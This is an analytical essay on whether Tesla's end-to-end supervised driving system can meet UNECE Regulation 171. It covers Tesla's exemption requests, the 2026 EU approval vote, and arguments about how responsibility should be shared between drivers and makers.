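Tesla says that its system doesn't fit Regulation 171, and its three reasons are useful for testing whether any end-to-end network could. First, the network chooses its path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, which Tesla calls incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems. Second, the regulation prevents some actions that the network has learned and that Tesla considers safe. Third, Tesla says the regulation's boundary conditions "limit usability and comfort".

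The first reason is partly right. Nobody can inspect the network and find where its competence with patrol cars ends, and retraining may move that limit anyway. But a short conventional program outside the network can restrict where drivers use the system. However the network makes its decisions, the program can check the map, the speed and the outside temperature, and prevent the network from turning on outside the permitted conditions.

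A maker can also declare how well a learned system performs in given conditions. Tesla already measures this on fixed routes in six European cities, where its system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests. Tesla says none of the roughly 77 tests it didn't pass were safety-critical. UNECE requires less, counting a system as having a capability if it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The track tests that officials witness are less demanding still. They require two successes in at most three runs, so a system that works 80% of the time would pass about nine times in ten.

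A maker can set limits on a learned system's use and test how often it succeeds within them. The maker can't guarantee that every scene within those limits is safe, but the same is true of conventional software. The test results apply only to the version tested, so the maker would have to repeat the tests after each update.

Tesla's third reason is only that boundaries are inconvenient. Its five exemption requests support this reading, since Tesla does not ask in any of them to leave the boundaries undeclared. The first two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself on motorways and other roads, without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the camera can monitor the driver. The fourth and fifth would allow faster cornering and, in some cases, driving above the detected speed limit to match traffic.

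Tesla's third request matters most for supervision. It would let the car start a manoeuvre even when it has detected an inattentive driver or is already showing a warning, which the original version of Regulation 171 forbids. The exemption could be justified for necessary lane changes, because abandoning one could be more dangerous than making it. But it would also cover lane changes that could wait, and these would then begin when the driver is least able to correct them.

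Some officials have asked about limits that Tesla might be expected to declare. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* quotes an email in which Jukka Juhola, of the Finnish transport authority, asked whether the system really allowed hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads. A manufacturer could respond by setting a minimum temperature for using the system. That limit would be crude and would rule out many dry winter roads, but drivers could understand it.

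### The European decision in December 2026

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. It used Article 39 of the EU's approval law. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) explains that Article 39 lets authorities exempt new technology from rules it doesn't meet. Eleven other EU countries then recognised the approval, most recently Italy on 19 November.

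An EU committee may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to all 27 countries. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries represent 28.6% of the EU's population, while approval needs at least 15 countries with 65%. Germany has said it supports approval. France was undecided in November, but according to AutoSpies' *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes* (2026), its transport minister has since promised a yes vote, following road tests in August and September and changes that Tesla made at France's request. If all 14 countries vote in favour, they will represent 62.4% of the population, so Tesla still needs at least one more country. Countries that allow the system at home don't have to vote for it in Brussels.

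The Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, says that after a rejection, the Dutch approval would lapse within six months and countries would withdraw the approvals based on it. Sweden's transport administration has objected to the setting that lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit. After a compromise with Germany, Tesla lowered the maximum from 50% over the limit to 10%.

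TechCentral.ie reports that an authority tests every update to the European version before release and can refuse it, whereas nobody approves such updates in advance in the United States. Updates can change the system's limits, and the testing gives somebody outside the company a chance to look for regressions, though it won't find every one.

The Dutch authority said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". This is limited evidence of safety. Tesla reports one major collision every 6 million miles, based mainly on North American driving. At that rate, about 2.5 would be expected over 24 million kilometres, with an 8% chance of none. The statement also does not specify which incidents count as relevant.

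### Whether it is fair to hold the driver responsible

UNECE says of partial automation that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The case against leaving it there can be put as an argument from foreseeability:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for not intervening only if they could have foreseen the need or could have stayed ready the whole time.
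2. Makers don't disclose some limits, and updates change others.
3. People can't reliably stay ready the whole time.
4. So responsibility for failures at those limits should not rest on the driver alone.

A critic of the first premise can point out that people often answer for harm they couldn't foresee in detail. Someone driving by hand can't know that a child will run out from behind a particular van, but still has to drive so that they can stop. Someone who turns on a fallible system has likewise chosen a risk, and could have driven by hand instead. The comparison holds up to a point, but someone driving by hand can slow down, which protects against hazards nobody has listed. The equivalent precaution for a supervising driver is constant readiness, so general foresight is enough only if the third premise is false.

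Makers can make a strong case against the second premise by arguing that disclosure doesn't matter because the duty to watch is already clear. Tesla states that the driver "retains full responsibility" for supervising the surroundings and intervening when necessary. On this view, drivers need only one rule, to watch everything, and updates don't change it. A maker also can't list faults it hasn't found, and a list might suggest that the car is safe everywhere else.

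The duty is clear, but drivers still need time to carry it out. In the earlier time budget for the patrol car, waiting one more second turned a narrow stop into a crash, and a driver who knew about the limit would not have waited at all. A maker that knows of such a limit and doesn't disclose it leaves drivers who follow their instructions with less time to react.

The Autopilot drivers in the MIT recordings stayed attentive, which is evidence against the third premise. People driving by hand also lapse, and imperfect human attention doesn't excuse them for running a red light, so a lapse is not an excuse in itself. But under partial automation the product helps to cause the lapse. UNECE accepts this when it warns that a better system is likely to reduce the driver's supervision over time. A maker that knows this and loosens its monitoring has contributed to the result.

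The conclusion is modest, since "not the driver alone" leaves room for the driver to carry most of the responsibility. Applied to particular cases, the argument might divide it like this:

| What happened | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| The driver hung a weight on the wheel and fell asleep | The driver, and the maker too if the monitor was easy to fool |
| The maker had warned about lane closures, and the driver watched but waited too long | Both |
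| The maker knew that an update had made braking for parked vehicles worse and didn't say so | The maker |
| Nobody knew of the limit, and the driver reacted as fast as people can | Nobody is to blame, but the maker is better placed to pay |

Courts can divide responsibility too. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver two-thirds responsible. Autopilot was on, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

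*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) applies a theory first developed for autonomous weapons, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the expectations of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its actions. The researchers take this to mean that a supervising driver must be fully aware of the role and adequately trained, though few drivers get such training.

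The researchers applied these conditions to the 103 interviews from 2022 with Tesla drivers. Tracking failed when bad weather or poor roads made the car perform worse than drivers expected. Tracing varied with drivers' self-confidence, how consistently they followed the safety instructions, and whether they were using Autopilot or the Beta system. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers inferred it from answers to other questions. Suryana and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed drivers disproportionately for crashes, even when the system's limits had left the drivers little chance to respond.

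The study supports the conclusion of the foreseeability argument, but it doesn't support shifting all the blame to the maker. Engineers as well as drivers can meet the tracing condition, but a driver's poor understanding of the car doesn't by itself make any particular engineer responsible. If nobody meets the condition, the theory implies a gap in responsibility that a law or contract has to fill.

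### Three positions on the supervising driver

One response is to keep the driver supervising and improve how the driver and the car work together. Fridman argues that driving is very hard, that people are very good at it, and that they can learn to work well with automation. On this view, a shared system needs exceptional sensing of the driver but only good perception of the road, while a driverless car needs the reverse. The prototype estimated the driver's glances, mental load and activity 30 times a second, and showed the driver how its software interpreted the scene and how uncertain that interpretation was.

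This position uses the driver's common sense about unfamiliar scenes, which current software lacks. It also fits the evidence that displays can help drivers catch silent failures. Its weakness is that even exceptional sensing may not reveal that a driver looking at the patrol car expects their own car to brake.

Fridman also wants each car to learn from its own driver until it behaves differently from every other car. The driver would then bear some responsibility for its failures, as a horse's trainer does for the horse, although Fridman stresses that this is not a legal framework. Such a car might suit its driver very well, but other owners' warnings would no longer apply to it, and an approval authority could not assess it by testing another car of the same model.

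A second position is to allow supervised automation only within narrow limits. BMW and Ford already have hands-free systems approved for European motorways. Drivers can remember limits like these, which exclude intersections and most pedestrians. But the closed lane is on a motorway, so a maker would still have to add a rule for closures or a lower speed at night. Drivers would also have to drive manually more often everywhere else.

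How much harm a restriction would do depends on whether supervised automation is safer than manual driving. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with supervised automation than in its own cars driven manually with active safety features on. But the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and Tesla says the figures are not causal estimates. If the automation causes even half of the reduction, banning its use outside motorways would cause some crashes as well as prevent others.

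The third position is to remove the supervising driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UNECE forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA, the international motoring federation, says that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Tesla is also moving in this direction. According to Teslarati, Tesla operates robotaxis in eight cities and has begun inviting selected customers to buy its driverless two-seater.

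This is the only position that removes the need for constant readiness, and it makes the company that controls the software responsible for the driving. But the car then has to handle every closed lane or stop safely before it, with nobody on board to catch a silent failure. If the software still needs a driver to step in occasionally, removing the driver would turn the failures that drivers now catch into crashes. Conditional automation reduces the need for readiness but doesn't remove it, since the person may still have to take over within seconds.

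Meanwhile, regulators are loosening the limits on partial automation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises a first set of amendments that allows the car to start manoeuvres by itself and to skip requests to hold the wheel. A second set extends this to roads other than motorways and tightens driver monitoring. UNECE's members adopted the second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), and it may meet part of what Tesla asked for.

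According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but warned that the changes might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that the amendments were meant to add new uses, not to correct safety problems. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data from any country that had it.
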